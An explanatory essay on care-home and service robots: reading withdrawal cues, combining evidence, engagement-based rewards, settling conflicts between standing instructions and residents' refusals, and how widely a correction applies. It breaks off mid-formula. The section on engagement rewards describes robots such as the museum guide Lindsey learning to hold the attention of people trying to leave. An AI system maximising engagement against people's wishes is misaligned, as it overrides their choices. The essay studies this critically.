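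The absence of any sign of withdrawal is no better as evidence of consent. Miyoshi, Okafuji and colleagues (2025), in *User Experience Estimation in Human-Robot Interaction via Multi-Instance Learning*, point out that someone who keeps eye contact with a robot may count as highly engaged while feeling uncomfortable or frustrated. They asked 22 people to rate each of ten short conversations with robots, and trained a model to predict those ratings from the person's face and voice. The model predicted the ratings better than human observers did. But one robot held all the conversations meant to be unpleasant and another held all the pleasant ones, so the model may partly have learned how people react to each robot. The participants, whose average age was about 21, also differ a good deal from care home residents.

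People may hold back even when correcting a robot is their job. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, had 60 people each watch a robot arm place 64 coloured shapes, and told them to push the arm whenever it needed correcting. Half supervised an arm programmed to place 75% of the shapes correctly, and half supervised one programmed to place 25% correctly. People withheld more of the necessary corrections from the less accurate arm. The researchers had expected the opposite, because they thought people would trust the better arm. If residents behave the same way, a robot that often makes mistakes will receive fewer complaints per mistake, and its software could easily interpret that as approval.

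### Learning from faces, words and choices

Several earlier experiments had robots adapt to people's reactions, with some success. *Learning Socially Appropriate Robo-waiter Behaviours through Real-time User Feedback* describes a robot waiter trained on crowd-sourced judgements of how to approach a customer and where to stand. It then adapted, in one version to the customer's facial expression and in another to what the customer said. The 21 people who compared the versions rated both as more enjoyable and sociable than a waiter that did not adapt and one that behaved at random. They also found the adaptive waiters' positions more appropriate. However, people playing customers presumably expect a waiter to come to the table, so the result is weak evidence about people who want a robot to stay away.

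Facial expressions may also be a less reliable guide with older people. For *Perception of Social Robots as Communication Partners in Healthcare for Older Adults* (2026), Yamamoto, Mayer and colleagues filmed 35 people aged 70 or over talking to a small humanoid robot and to a human stranger. Standard software sorted their expressions into seven categories. When the researchers watched the videos, they found that "sad" and "disgust" often appeared while a participant was concentrating on a question or thinking of an answer. People lower their brows when they think hard, and the software tends to classify a lowered brow as a negative emotion. The researchers did not measure how often this happened, so there is no figure yet with which to correct for it. A robot rewarded according to the same software's output would learn to avoid questions that made people think.

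A robot can rule out some false readings by checking when a signal occurred. Weber, Ritschel and colleagues (2018), in *How to Shape the Humor of a Robot*, built a robot that learned which jokes, noises and grimaces a listener liked from smiles and laughter alone. For jokes, it counted only reactions from the punchline onwards, since an earlier smile was unlikely to be about the joke. In a test with 24 people, it did significantly better than a version that did not learn. The care-home robot could use a similar check. If a resident was already facing the window before it spoke, her position is not a reaction to its greeting, though it may still mean that she wants to be alone.

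Another experiment, with a different group of 24, compared explicit and implicit feedback directly. University students spent at least five 20-minute sessions with Mini, a desktop robot that showed photographs and videos and played music. For eight of them, the robot learned their preferences by asking for a rating from 0 to 5 after every activity. For another eight, it calculated a rating from their behaviour:

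rating = 2 × (the student chose the activity) + 2 × (the student let it finish) + (it lasted about as long as usual)

Each bracket is 1 if true and 0 if false. For the last eight, the robot asked about half the time and averaged the answer with the calculated rating. The rest of the time, it used the calculated rating alone. The researchers then compared what the robot had learned with ratings the students had given in a survey beforehand. The typical error was 1.36 points with explicit feedback, 1.66 with implicit feedback and 0.77 with both.

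The formula shows why behaviour alone did worst. If a student chose a song and stopped it early because her phone rang, the formula would usually give the song 2 out of 5, the same as if she had hated it. More surprisingly, combining this poor signal with the students' own answers worked better than using the answers alone. Perhaps the combination evened out their changes of mind, but with eight people in each group, the difference might also come from chance differences between the groups. The students were also rating entertainment, where a wrong guess only means a dull three minutes.

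### Combining several cues

Because each faint sign is weak evidence, designers naturally want to add several together. Bayes' rule is the standard way to do it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one resident in five wants to be left alone when the robot meets her in the lounge. The probability is 0.2, so the odds are 0.2 to 0.8, or 0.25. The resident turns away. If people who want to be left alone do this three times as often as the others, the odds triple:

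0.25 × 3 = 0.75, a probability of 0.75 / 1.75 ≈ 0.43

Then she gives a curt reply, which is twice as common among people who want to be left alone:

0.75 × 2 = 1.5, a probability of 1.5 / 2.5 = 0.60

The robot first estimated that the resident probably did not mind its company, and now estimates that she probably does. But the second multiplication is valid only if, among residents who want the same thing, those who turn away are no more likely than the rest to answer curtly. That assumption fails when a television is on, because someone following a programme looks at the screen and answers in one word, whatever she feels about the robot.

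Counting 1,000 such meetings makes the difference visible. In 200 of them the resident wants to be left alone, and in 800 she does not:

| | Wants to be left alone (200) | Does not (800) |
|---|---|---|
| Turns away | 120 | 160 |
| Answers curtly | 120 | 240 |
| Does both, if the cues are independent | 72 | 48 |
| Does both, if they share a cause | 90 | 120 |

The first two rows give the ratios of three and two used above. If the cues are independent, 72 of the 120 residents who turn away and answer curtly want to be left alone, which is 0.60. In the last row, three-quarters of the residents who turn away also answer curtly, whether or not they want to be left alone. Of the 210 who do both, 90 want to be left alone. That is 0.43, the same as for turning away on its own, so the curt reply adds no information.

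The second factor should therefore be how much more common a curt reply is *among people who have already turned away*. This factor may be between one and two, or even below one, and a designer can find it only by counting how often the cues occur together.

Correlation is hard to avoid in the measurements that robots take. If a resident turns her chair to the window, her head and torso turn and her head moves further away. Software that treated these as three independent cues, each tripling the odds, would raise the odds from 0.25 to 0.25 × 27 = 6.75, a probability of 0.87, because of a single movement. Repeated readings are also correlated, so a camera that records her back once a second for ten seconds has not made ten independent observations of her wishes. The simplest safeguard is to group cues that probably have the same cause and count only the strongest in each group.

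The starting figure matters as much as the cues. One in five might be right for the lounge in the morning but far too low for the corridor where residents nap after lunch. A figure of 0.43 or 0.60 is also only an estimate of the situation. Whether the robot should leave, lower its voice or ask depends on how much harm each mistake would do.

### When engagement is the reward

A robot can detect withdrawal perfectly and still learn to prevent it rather than respect it. A reinforcement learner uses its readings to raise its reward, and many designers have made engagement the reward, so the robot is rewarded for holding the attention of people who are trying to leave. If a joke, a louder voice or a position in the doorway makes a resident look back at the robot, the reward goes up and the robot does it more often.

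The museum guide robot Lindsey is a good test because it learned in this way among the public. *Learning on the Job* (Del Duchetto and Hanheide, 2022) describes the wheeled robot, which gives tours of the archaeology gallery at a museum in Lincoln, England. In its first 103 days it gave more than 2,300 tours, but visitors stayed to the end of only about 18%. For eight weeks from December 2021, the researchers let it choose the order of the exhibits and whether to say more about each one. A model used the robot's camera to score visitors' engagement about once a second. The average score over each action was classed as low, medium or high, and this set the reward.

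The reward for an action was a random number between 0 and ⅓ for low engagement, between ⅓ and ⅔ for medium, and between ⅔ and 1 for high. It was never negative, and Del Duchetto and Hanheide note that this favours longer tours. On average, one action with a highly engaged visitor who then leaves earns about 0.83, less than the total of about 1 from six actions with a visitor who stays but shows low engagement. If a visitor presses stop or walks off, the robot loses only the reward it would have earned from the rest of the tour.

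The visitors did stay longer. They saw 22.8% more exhibits than before, and the rate of completed tours rose by over 30%. Both figures fell back when the researchers restored the fixed tour for two weeks, so the learned behaviour was probably the cause. Yet average engagement was lower while the robot was learning than in the periods before and after. The researchers suggest that face masks interfered with the model, but that would not explain why engagement recovered in the last two weeks, unless fewer visitors were wearing masks by then. Alternatively, the robot may have kept visitors who would otherwise have left, and their boredom may have lowered the average.

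Calling this coercion would be unfair, because visitors had asked for the tour and could walk away from it, and by the later stops the robot was giving extra descriptions only to people whose engagement was medium or high. A program that maximises engagement can therefore learn to hold back, but only if talking to bored people lowers its reward later on. On the fixed tour, the robot had asked visitors whether they wanted to hear more, but on the learned tour it decided for them. Visitors lost an easy way to say no, and their answers had also been the robot's clearest evidence of what they wanted.

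A private home is a harder case because people cannot leave it for good. In *Developing autonomous behaviors for a consumer robot to hang out near people*, Lee, Atrash and colleagues describe how Amazon's household robot Astro decides which room to wait in. The first version went wherever people had used it most at that hour. Each use in a room made the robot more likely to return there, so it settled into one or two rooms, and its owners complained that these were often empty. Maximising use led the robot to neglect people rather than pester them. The next prototype searched from room to room until it found somebody, even someone who had gone elsewhere for some peace, and people found it disruptive and excessive.

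The third version was a compromise. The robot stays where it has recently detected someone. Otherwise it tries up to three rooms, choosing each with probability

P(r) = (1 − ε) × (uses in room r / uses in all rooms) + ε / N

where N is the number of rooms and ε, between 0 and 1, sets how often it explores rooms where people seldom use it. Amazon recruited 12 employees who worked on Astro, but only five provided usable data on behaviour and six on opinions. They lived with the first version for at least a week and then with the third. In all five homes the robot detected people more of the time, in one case 12% of the hours when the participant was at home, up from 4%. Median satisfaction rose from 2 to 5.5 out of 7. Everyone tried the versions in the same order, and some improvement may come from knowing which was new.

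Like Lindsey's reward, the measure of success ignores whether people want company. It counts all time spent near them. If someone leaves the lounge to get away from the robot, the software records only that the lounge is empty, which prompts the robot to start looking for people. Lee and colleagues do list minimising disruption and making people comfortable among their design principles. They also describe a remedy in which a user says the robot should never wait in the office, and it leaves and stays away in future. They consider such corrections the most reliable source of information about preferences, but did not test them in this study.

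Holding a user's attention can be the wrong goal for a robot, even when the user gives it gladly. *Beyond Usability* (2026) reports an eight-week trial in the homes of 40 autistic children, some of whom kept a social robot while the others had it taken away after an initial period of use. The children who kept the robot became less anxious, and it scored exceptionally well for usability. But these children improved less at recognising emotions than the other group, and their parents reported lower social motivation. An engagement score would have missed both drawbacks. In interviews, guardians said that losing the robot had sometimes led a child to seek out people.

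A better reward for the care-home robot would at least stop counting a resident's attention once she has shown signs of wanting to be alone, so the robot would get no reward for winning her back. A request for quiet should be handled separately from the reward, by the rule that removes "greet aloud" whatever its score. Lindsey's software could already include such a rule, because it restricts the robot to a list of permitted actions at every step. This list prevents the robot from describing an exhibit before it has led the visitors there.

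## Choosing between a standing instruction and a person's request

It is easy to decide that the robot should drop the greeting when a resident asks for quiet, because nobody is much worse off without it. It is harder to decide whether it should drop the medicine reminder. Suppose a resident's tablet is due at eight in the evening, but she has turned her chair to the window and answered the robot curtly, or has said outright that she wants to be left alone. The robot has to act within seconds, long before anyone could approve a lasting change to its rules. The right response depends largely on why the home set the reminder and who is asking the robot to drop it.

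### Who may suspend an instruction

A care home's standing instructions fall roughly into three classes. Safety and legal duties, such as stopping when someone is in the way or calling for help when a smoke alarm sounds, prevent serious harm or meet a legal requirement. Operator procedures, such as the 15:00 vacuuming and the medicine reminder, organise the home's work. Courtesy defaults, such as greeting people aloud, are meant to please the people who receive them.

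The table shows one workable way to decide who may suspend each class for a single occasion. A real home would have to check it against local law.

| | Safety and legal duties | Operator procedures | Courtesy defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person affected | No | She may decline or postpone for herself | Yes, for herself |
| Visitor | No | No, but staff should hear what the visitor said | Yes, for the visitor's own dealings with the robot |
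| Staff | Only under a written procedure, such as one for fire drills | Yes, for the occasion | Yes |
| Operator | Only as far as the law allows | Yes | Yes |

*ICRA Roboethics Challenge 2023* (2023) proposes a care-home robot that may disobey people. It draws on a revision of Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics in which a robot no longer has to obey every human, but must respond to people as appropriate for their roles.

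Verifying a person's role is harder than listing the possible roles. A robot may not be able to tell a visiting daughter from an agency nurse on her first shift, and if it cannot, it should treat the speaker as a visitor. If the daughter then says "Leave her, she's exhausted", she has no authority to suspend the reminder, but her words are good evidence about her mother's state.

The robot can also require less authority for requests that would do little harm if mistaken. Anyone should be able to pause the vacuuming, since the worst result is a dusty carpet, but no resident or visitor should be able to make the robot ignore the smoke alarm.

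Two residents may also disagree when neither has authority over the other. In an imagined case from Scientific American, both want the television remote. The robot hands it to one and explains to the other that she watched her favourite programme the day before. Taking turns would work just as well for a quarrel about the vacuuming.

The medicine reminder is hard to classify because the home's procedure rests on a duty of care. In most legal systems, an adult may refuse medicine if she has capacity, meaning she can understand and weigh the decision. So the resident can decline her tablet, but she cannot release the home from its duty to offer it and to know whether she took it.

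### When the usual tie-breakers disagree

Lawyers have long used three maxims to settle conflicts between rules. A later rule prevails over an earlier one, a specific rule over a general one, and a higher authority over a lower one. *A Defeasible Deontic Calculus for Resolving Norm Conflicts* (2024) gives an everyday example. Weeks ago, your sister told you not to help her cook, and now she asks you to help with some vegetables. Her request is later and more specific than her instruction, so you help. The paper formalises this reasoning in a defeasible logic, in which a conclusion holds unless a better-supported one contradicts it.

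Software can do this kind of reasoning reliably if the sentences are clear. *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms* (2026) describes SocialBot, a program that receives conflicting statements about what people want, one sentence at a time, and then answers a question about what to do. It answered correctly in all 1,536 constructed cases, each with five possible responses. The paper compares this result with random guessing, a low standard for a program built to follow logical rules. The test also used constrained English, so it is better evidence that the logic works than that a robot could understand a resident's hints.

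For the medicine reminder, the maxims conflict. The resident said "leave me alone" after the operator gave the instruction, but the instruction is more specific because it names a tablet and a time. The operator has higher authority over the home's procedures, while the resident has higher authority over her own body. Resolving the conflict requires deciding how a refusal should affect a duty, and there are three main answers.

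### Letting a refusal end the interaction

On the first view, the robot leaves as soon as the resident refuses a reminder, and it doesn't come back to repeat it in another form. Younger adults can skip a tablet without a machine pursuing them, and age alone does not make a person less able to run her own life. If the robot responds to every "no" by trying something else, the resident has no way to refuse. The rule is also easy to explain and test, and residents may tolerate a robot more readily if they know they can send it away.

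Singh (2022), in *Consent as a Foundation for Responsible Autonomy*, gives this view some theoretical support. He argues that software acting on people's behalf must accommodate their desires while it is running, and he proposes consent as a foundation for this. If a designer relies only on permissions collected at installation, the robot would keep reminding a resident who agreed to reminders in March but wants none tonight.

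The main objection is that the robot may misunderstand what the resident is refusing. "Leave me alone" might mean that she doesn't want to talk, and she may have forgotten that a tablet is due. If so, she has not made a decision about the tablet. She may also lack capacity that evening because of dementia, an infection or a fall in blood sugar, and a robot cannot judge whether she does. In either case, leaving in silence would deprive her of help she might have wanted.

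### Keeping the duty until someone with authority lifts it

On the opposite view, the robot should give the reminder unless a nurse or the operator has told it not to. Unlike the robot, the doctor who prescribed the tablet knows what happens if the resident misses it. The reminder takes five seconds. If something goes wrong, the home can show that it followed its procedure. A resident who refuses everything on bad days also still gets her medicine on the days when a second prompt is enough.

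Having the robot follow a standing instruction until someone with authority changes it works well for the duty to stop when someone is in the way, because nobody needs to negotiate about that duty, but it works badly for reminders. The person with authority may be at the other end of the building, and until she arrives the robot has to keep reminding someone who has asked it to stop. Residents or staff might respond by unplugging the robot, and then nobody gets any reminders. A moral objection is that an operator's authority to schedule a reminder doesn't obviously include authority to make a competent adult listen to it.

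### Keeping the purpose by a less intrusive means

The third view separates the purpose of the reminder from the usual way of giving it. The home wants the resident to have a real chance to take her tablet, and it wants to know if she doesn't. Speaking aloud is one way to do that, but the robot could also show a silent message on its screen, come back in twenty minutes, or leave and tell a nurse.

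*ICRA Roboethics Challenge 2023* applies a similar approach to a resident called Mohammed, who asks the robot to fetch a bag that may contain cigarettes. A flat refusal could embarrass him, even if the home forbids smoking. The paper proposes that the robot explain why it will not obey and offer another solution if it can.

Anderson and Anderson, in *Toward ethical intelligent autonomous healthcare agents*, imagine an eldercare robot, ETHEL, reminding a resident to take his medicine. He is busy talking and says he will take it later, and the robot agrees to wait because the medicine is only meant to make him more comfortable. By the second reminder, a doctor has indicated that the resident will soon be in a lot of pain without it. He ignores the robot, so it explains the problem. When he still does not respond, it tells a nurse.

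This approach has its own difficulties. A resident facing the window will not see a silent message. A nurse who comes into the room may disturb her more than the robot's voice would have. A robot with a long list of alternatives could pester someone all evening. The home therefore needs to limit it to perhaps one quiet attempt before it hands over to a person.

Even so, keeping the instruction's purpose is the best of the three options for operator procedures, because the robot can respect the resident's wish without assuming that she has decided against the tablet. If someone refuses a greeting, the robot can stop there, because the greeting has no further purpose to protect. Safety duties should stand until someone with authority lifts them.

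### Weighing autonomy against beneficence

Care ethicists usually describe the medicine problem as a conflict between autonomy, a person's control over her own life, and beneficence, the duty to act for her good. A Robohub survey described an elderly woman called Annie who refuses her medication at home, and asked readers how her robot should respond. Researchers have also tried to build the trade-off into software.

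Anderson and Anderson start from prima facie duties, which are binding unless another duty overrides them. Philosophers who hold this view have not supplied a formula for deciding which duty wins, so the researchers had a program infer one from cases in which ethicists agree on the answer. It scores each action by how far it satisfies or violates three duties: to minimise harm, to maximise benefit and to respect autonomy. It then subtracts the scores for not notifying an overseer, such as a nurse, from the scores for notifying one. Writing Δ for each difference, the robot should notify if

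Δharm ≥ 1, or
Δbenefit ≥ 3, or
Δharm ≥ −1 and Δbenefit ≥ −3 and Δautonomy ≥ −1

A positive Δharm means that notifying does more to *prevent* harm than keeping quiet does. In one of the paper's examples, notifying scores +1 on harm and −1 on autonomy, while keeping quiet scores −1 and +1. The differences are +2 and −2, so the first line applies and the robot tells the nurse. For a tablet that only adds comfort, the differences might be 0 for harm, 2 for benefit and −2 for autonomy. None of the lines applies, so the robot accepts the refusal.

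The first line does not mention autonomy, so the robot will notify a nurse whenever doing so prevents even one degree more harm, however much autonomy the resident loses. This is easier to defend than forcing someone to take a tablet, because the nurse can still respect the resident's decision. But a woman who has refused the same heart tablet every night, after discussing it with her doctor, would still have a nurse come to her door each time.

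Ramanayake and Nallur (2024), in *Virtue Ethics For Ethically Tunable Robotic Assistants*, simulated a closely related case. A resident acknowledges a reminder to take his medicine but does not take it. The robot can report this to a care worker at once, only record it, or remind him again. A built-in rule requires the robot to report, but the robot can bend the rule if an experienced care practitioner's opinions on similar cases support doing so and the result fits the robot's "character", its settings for how much weight to give autonomy, wellbeing and risk.

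The simulation scores autonomy from −1 for physically restraining the resident to +1 for obeying him. Recording the missed dose scores 0.5, while reporting it to a care worker scores −0.7, the same as disobeying him. Each further reminder lowers the score by 0.1, so the seventh follow-up scores as badly as a report. Reporting is a serious intrusion on this scale, which is a reason not to treat it as the gentle option.

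The researchers ran six cases with four characters. All four alerted the care worker as soon as the resident failed to take a high-impact medicine such as insulin. They did the same for a medium-impact medicine, such as blood-pressure tablets, if he had already missed two doses. The characters differed mainly over low-impact medicine such as a painkiller. When the resident had missed no earlier doses, one that favoured autonomy and tolerated risk recorded the lapse after two follow-ups, one that favoured wellbeing eventually alerted the care worker, and a cautious one that favoured autonomy kept reminding him.

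Two ethicists, but no residents, rated the robots' behaviour from 1 to 5, and 47 of the 48 ratings were 3 or higher. The exception was a 2 for a robot that kept asking a resident to take low-impact medicine. The researchers had told the ethicists to take each robot's character into account, and one ethicist marked two robots down for not favouring autonomy as strongly as their settings implied. The ratings therefore partly measure whether each robot followed its settings, which could themselves be wrong.

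The simulation suggests that the choice of character makes the most difference for the least important medicines. A home could let residents choose how persistent the robot should be about painkillers, and set one firm policy for insulin.

### A request for privacy when the risk is high

*Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (Silva Junior, Marsso and colleagues, 2026) describes a sharper conflict, in a network of body sensors that monitors a patient's vital signs. The patient asks the system to stop monitoring her while her assessed risk is high, and one rule then requires it to notify a caregiver. But she also asks for privacy and does not consent to the system involving anyone else, so another rule blocks the notification.

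Each rule makes sense alone. Software can find conflicts between such rules by translating them into logic and searching for a situation that triggers one rule while another prevents the response it requires. Kolyakov and colleagues, who built the checker, call this a situational conflict because the rules are compatible most of the time. They also tested shorter reports that leave out sensor readings irrelevant to the conflict. All four people in the test, among them a doctor and a philosopher, resolved conflicts faster with the shorter reports, though they were working on different examples and the newer tool also had autocomplete.

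A checker can find the conflict but cannot settle it. Silva Junior and colleagues use a distinction between hard ethics, which covers fixed constraints such as safety and certification, and soft ethics, which covers values such as autonomy and privacy that allow trade-offs. Classifying privacy as soft would seem to favour the caregiver, but it would also prejudge the case. The patient's consent is a legal matter too, and Silva Junior and colleagues list health and data-protection regulations among its sources.

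It is more useful to split up what the patient has asked for. She may object to the sensors, to the system sending her readings elsewhere, or to people knowing about her condition. An engineer could replace the two conflicting rules with a single one, here in plain language:

If a patient asks a social robot to stop monitoring her, it should stop unless her risk is high. If her risk is high, the robot should show her the reading and ask her to confirm. Once she confirms, it should stop monitoring and tell the caregiver only that monitoring is off.

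This invented rule still overrides part of her request, because the caregiver learns something she wanted to keep private. But she gets the information she needs to make a decision, and nobody else sees her readings.

Silva Junior and colleagues held a negotiation about a related conflict, in which a patient withdraws part of her consent while the system is already tracking her vital signs outdoors. The system's engineer negotiated with two experts in software requirements and explained that switching off the sensors would undermine the system's main function. They agreed to anonymise the data and change how the system transmits it, and they removed the requirement that restricted outdoor tracking.

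The patient asked for less tracking, but the sensors stayed on. That might be acceptable to her if she had a say in it, but no patient took part. Anonymising the data also creates a practical problem, because a nurse can do little with a warning about an unidentified patient. The system would need a protected way to recover the name in an emergency, and the patient should know that it exists.

### Enforcing the rules while the robot works

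De Sanctis and colleagues built software that applies such rules to a robot in operation. In a repeating loop, a monitor turns sensor readings into conditions, such as "the room is too warm", and a separate program checks these against the rules to produce a list of obligations. Another component converts the obligations into tasks. Once the robot reaches a state where it can safely change what it is doing, these tasks take precedence over whatever it had planned.

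While the robot is operating, the order of a rule's "unless" clauses resolves clashes within that rule. Engineers deal with clashes between rules mostly before the robot starts. They can declare that two obligations, such as opening and closing the same door, must never hold together, and then run the rules on random inputs to look for violations. They could declare the same for notifying a caregiver and keeping quiet. The loop follows priorities that people have already chosen, so it would not work out a fair answer to a conflict that nobody had foreseen.

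Several rules for the rehabilitation robot fulfil a duty's purpose by other means. When the room is too hot for exercise but the patient may want the door shut for privacy, the robot asks whether it may leave the door open. If the patient agrees, it starts the session. If not, it closes the door, alerts a nurse and does not start the session, because exercising in the heat could be dangerous. At mealtimes, the robot gently wakes a sleeping patient unless the patient is in REM sleep, the stage in which people dream most. In that case, it lets the patient sleep and informs a nurse.

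In the 750 simulated tests described earlier, the slowest response took 104 milliseconds and 99% took no more than 93. Another 5,500 tests used 110 artificial rule sets with 10 to 60 rules each. Evaluation time grew roughly with the square of the total number of clauses, but it stayed under 300 milliseconds for about half of the sets, including some with around 300 clauses. A care home would probably need far fewer clauses, so speed should not be an obstacle.

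The researchers took the correct answers for the 750 tests from the rules themselves, so a rule that made the robot treat a patient badly would have passed as long as the software applied it correctly. They also demonstrated one rule on ARI, a humanoid robot, but that prototype did not yet support time limits, which a medicine reminder needs for instructions such as "tell a nurse if she hasn't taken it within half an hour".

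### When to call for help against someone's wishes

Calinescu and colleagues use the example of a home-care robot that a project called ALMI built for people with mild cognitive and physical impairments. Its rules set conflicting time limits. The robot must call emergency support within two minutes of a smoke alarm. If someone is on the floor, it has four minutes to call, but if that person does not assent, it must *not* call for four minutes (three in the paper's explanation of the conflict).

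Suppose a man falls at 10:00 and tells the robot not to call anyone. One rule then forbids the robot to call before 10:04. At 10:01 the smoke alarm goes off, and another rule requires the robot to call by 10:03, so it cannot obey both.

One solution Calinescu and colleagues suggest is to cut the prohibition to one minute. The robot may then call from 10:01, so it has enough time if an alarm sounds after the fall. But this weakens the man's refusal even when there is no fire, because after a minute the rule no longer prevents the robot from calling. It would be better to keep the longer prohibition and make an exception for smoke, because a fire endangers other people too and he has no authority to refuse help on their behalf. The researchers describe a similar approach when discussing implementation, in which a higher-priority event such as a smoke alarm overrides the prohibition.

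In another of their examples, one candidate design gave priority to finishing the robot's current task, fetching ingredients for a meal. A verification tool found a sequence of events in which the robot called for help five minutes after a fall instead of within four, although the user had agreed to the call. The engineers had to revise the design so that fetching food could not delay the call.

### Putting a price on the medicine reminder

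For operator procedures, where several responses may be acceptable, a robot can compare their expected costs. Take the resident at the window, and suppose that the robot has combined her posture and her curt reply into a 0.6 chance that she wants to be left alone. All the other figures are invented too. If she does want to be left alone, speaking to her costs 3 units of intrusion, a silent display costs 0.5 and withdrawing costs nothing. A missed dose costs 10. The chance of one is 0.02 if the robot speaks, 0.10 if it uses the display, and 0.05 if it withdraws and tells a nurse, which also takes 1 unit of staff time. The formula is

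expected cost = 0.6 × intrusion + 10 × chance of a missed dose + staff time

| Action | Intrusion | Missed dose | Staff time | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speak | 1.8 | 0.2 | 0 | 2.0 |
| Silent display | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0 | **1.3** |
| Withdraw and tell a nurse | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |

The silent display has the lowest total penalty. If the medicine is more important and the penalty for a missed dose is 100, the totals become 3.8 for speaking, 10.3 for the display and 6.0 for telling a nurse, so the robot should speak. The display is best when the penalty for a missed dose is below 14, telling a nurse is best from there to about 27, and speaking is best above that.

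The calculation also shows that the robot doesn't need to interpret the resident's mood very precisely to make this decision. If her posture and her curt reply had a common cause, the chance that she wants to be left alone might be only 0.43. With a missed dose scored at 10, the expected loss would then be about 1.5 for speaking and about 1.2 for the display, so the display would still be the best option. Speaking becomes the best option only when the chance falls below 0.32.

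The table needs a realistic figure for the intrusion caused by telling the nurse. The current figure is zero, whereas Ramanayake and Nallur score a report to a care worker as badly as disobedience. If the nurse's visit counts as 2 units of intrusion when the resident wants to be left alone, the score for withdrawing rises from 1.5 to 2.7, making it the worst option. The chance of a missed dose would also rise on a night when the only nurse is busy elsewhere.

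### Whether a right to refuse can be a cost

Suppose the resident says clearly, "Please don't talk to me." There is no longer any doubt about what she wants, so the 0.6 becomes 1. With the penalty for a missed dose set at 100, the penalty is 3 + 2 = 5.0 for speaking, 10.5 for using the display and 6.0 for telling a nurse. Her refusal has raised the penalty for speaking from 3.8 to 5.0, but that is still the lowest of the three, so the robot speaks to her anyway.

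A sufficiently important medicine can outweigh any finite penalty for ignoring her. A defender of penalties might raise the one for intrusion to 5 units. Speaking would then carry a total penalty of 7.0, and the robot would tell the nurse. But if the penalty for a missed dose is 1,000, the totals are 25 for speaking and 51 for telling the nurse, so the robot speaks again. An infinite penalty for intrusion would stop the robot from ever giving a reminder aloud, because even a 1% chance that someone wants to be left alone would make the total for speaking infinite.

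Still, there is a case for giving a refusal a finite weight. Few people think that a wish for quiet should prevail whatever the consequences, and to set a number the home must state how much harm it would accept. If the home calls the refusal absolute but makes exceptions whenever a nurse is worried, residents can't know when their refusal will be respected.

It is a problem to treat a refusal as just one more penalty to add up. If the resident has a right to refuse conversation, her refusal should remove "speak" from the robot's options before it compares their penalties. With the penalty for a missed dose set at 100, using the display would then score 10.5 and telling the nurse 6.0, so the robot would choose the lower score and tell the nurse. Respecting her wish raises the chance of a missed dose from 2% to 5%, or three more missed doses per hundred such refusals. The home can decide whether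 that increase is acceptable, and can reduce it by getting a nurse there sooner.

Safety duties come first, so the robot may speak to warn a resident of a fire even if she has asked it not to talk. Otherwise, it rules out anything she has clearly refused and compares the drawbacks of the remaining options. It should treat a curt answer or a turned back only as evidence in that comparison, because ruling out options on a guess would produce a robot that never speaks. The home therefore has to specify what counts as a clear refusal, such as a direct request or a press of the stop button.

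The norm also has to specify what the refusal covers. A resident may not want to talk but still be willing to take her pill, or she may refuse the pill without minding that the nurse knows. If she objects to that as well, the robot should tell her on its screen that it has to inform the nurse, and then do so without speaking. The nurse can find out whether she has the capacity to decide and understands what the pill is for. If she does and still refuses, the nurse should record her decision and also leave her alone.

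## Deciding how far a correction applies

When a resident says "Quiet, please", the robot can stop vacuuming within a second. It then has to decide what to do at the same time tomorrow, in another room, or near another resident. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CRAFT*, call this the correction's reach, meaning the later situations to which it should apply.

In one example, a robot brings a glass of water to someone working at a table. It puts the glass beside a laptop, near the table's edge, and the person says, "Not there." The household might want drinks kept away from laptops, or away from edges, and the objection fits both rules. On the next delivery, the laptop is in the middle of the table, so the original spot is acceptable under the laptop rule but still wrong under the edge rule. The household's rule has not changed, but the robot cannot tell from one correction which rule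 it is.

### What "quiet, please" could mean

Suppose a woman is on the telephone in the lounge at 15:00. The robot comes in with its vacuum running and greets her aloud, and she says, "Quiet, please." She could mean any of the following:

| What she might want | Later event that would point to it |
|---|---|
| Quiet while she is on the telephone | The next day at 15:00 she has no call, and she chats to the robot while it vacuums |
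| Quiet whenever the robot is near her | She objects in the corridor one morning, when she is not on the telephone |
| Quiet in the lounge at 15:00, for everyone | On a day when she is out, another resident objects there at 15:00 |
| Quiet in the lounge at any hour | Another resident objects there at 10:00 |
| No vacuuming, though talking is fine | During her next call she smiles at a greeting but objects to the vacuum |
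| No talking, though vacuuming is fine | During her next call she ignores the vacuum but shushes the greeting |

The list is far from complete. Her request could cover only her or everybody, only the lounge or the whole building, only three o'clock or all day, only telephone calls or any activity, and only the vacuum or every noise. These five choices give 2⁵ = 32 combinations, all of which fit what she said. The later events aren't conclusive either, since a resident who objects at 10:00 may have a headache.

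If the robot interprets a resident's request for quiet during a phone call too narrowly, it repeats the offence. It might keep quiet only for calls in the lounge at three, then greet her loudly when she telephones from her room that evening. She has to correct it again, and after a few rounds she may give up or ask someone to switch it off. If the robot interprets the request too broadly, people lose useful services. It might stop greeting residents who enjoy it, stop cleaning the lounge, or stop giving spoken medicine reminders to someone who cannot read its screen.

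Overly broad readings of a correction are harder to discover than overly narrow ones. If a robot applies a correction too narrowly, it soon hears another complaint and can improve. But if it stops greeting people, it gets no reactions to learn from, so it can go on making the mistake indefinitely. Where a mistake would do little harm, the robot could occasionally test the limits of a correction, for example by greeting a different resident softly in the lounge the next morning.

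### How CRAFT combines memory with rules

CRAFT is a software framework for robots that learn the unwritten requirements of their workplace while their physical skills stay fixed. For each job, the robot sees a scene and a list of possible actions. If it completes an action, it receives a yes or no for that action only, without a reason. It gets no feedback if it chooses not to act or if the movement fails, so it doesn't learn a false rule about where things belong from a failed movement.

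Zhang and colleagues propose a method for this setting, the scope ladder, which estimates the probability that each action is acceptable in three ways:

- **Memory** looks up the three most similar scenes in which the robot has feedback on the same action, and takes a vote in which closer scenes count for more.
- **Explicit rules** are a list of about 1,800 candidates per site, generated from a hand-written grammar. One might be "choose the leftmost object", another "avoid any target with something within 8 cm of it".
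- **An open learner** fits a simple statistical model (logistic regression) to what the robot perceives, to catch patterns that no rule on the list can express.

After each verdict, the software multiplies the weight of every rule that predicted it by 0.95 and the weight of every other rule by 0.05, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. In the laptop example with just two rules of equal weight, "Not there" fits both, so each stays at 50%. If the robot tries the same spot again after the laptop has moved, and the person accepts it, the laptop rule rises to 95%.

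The ladder combines the three estimates as a weighted average:

p(a) = Σ ω_c p_c(a), where ω_c ∝ π_c × L_c

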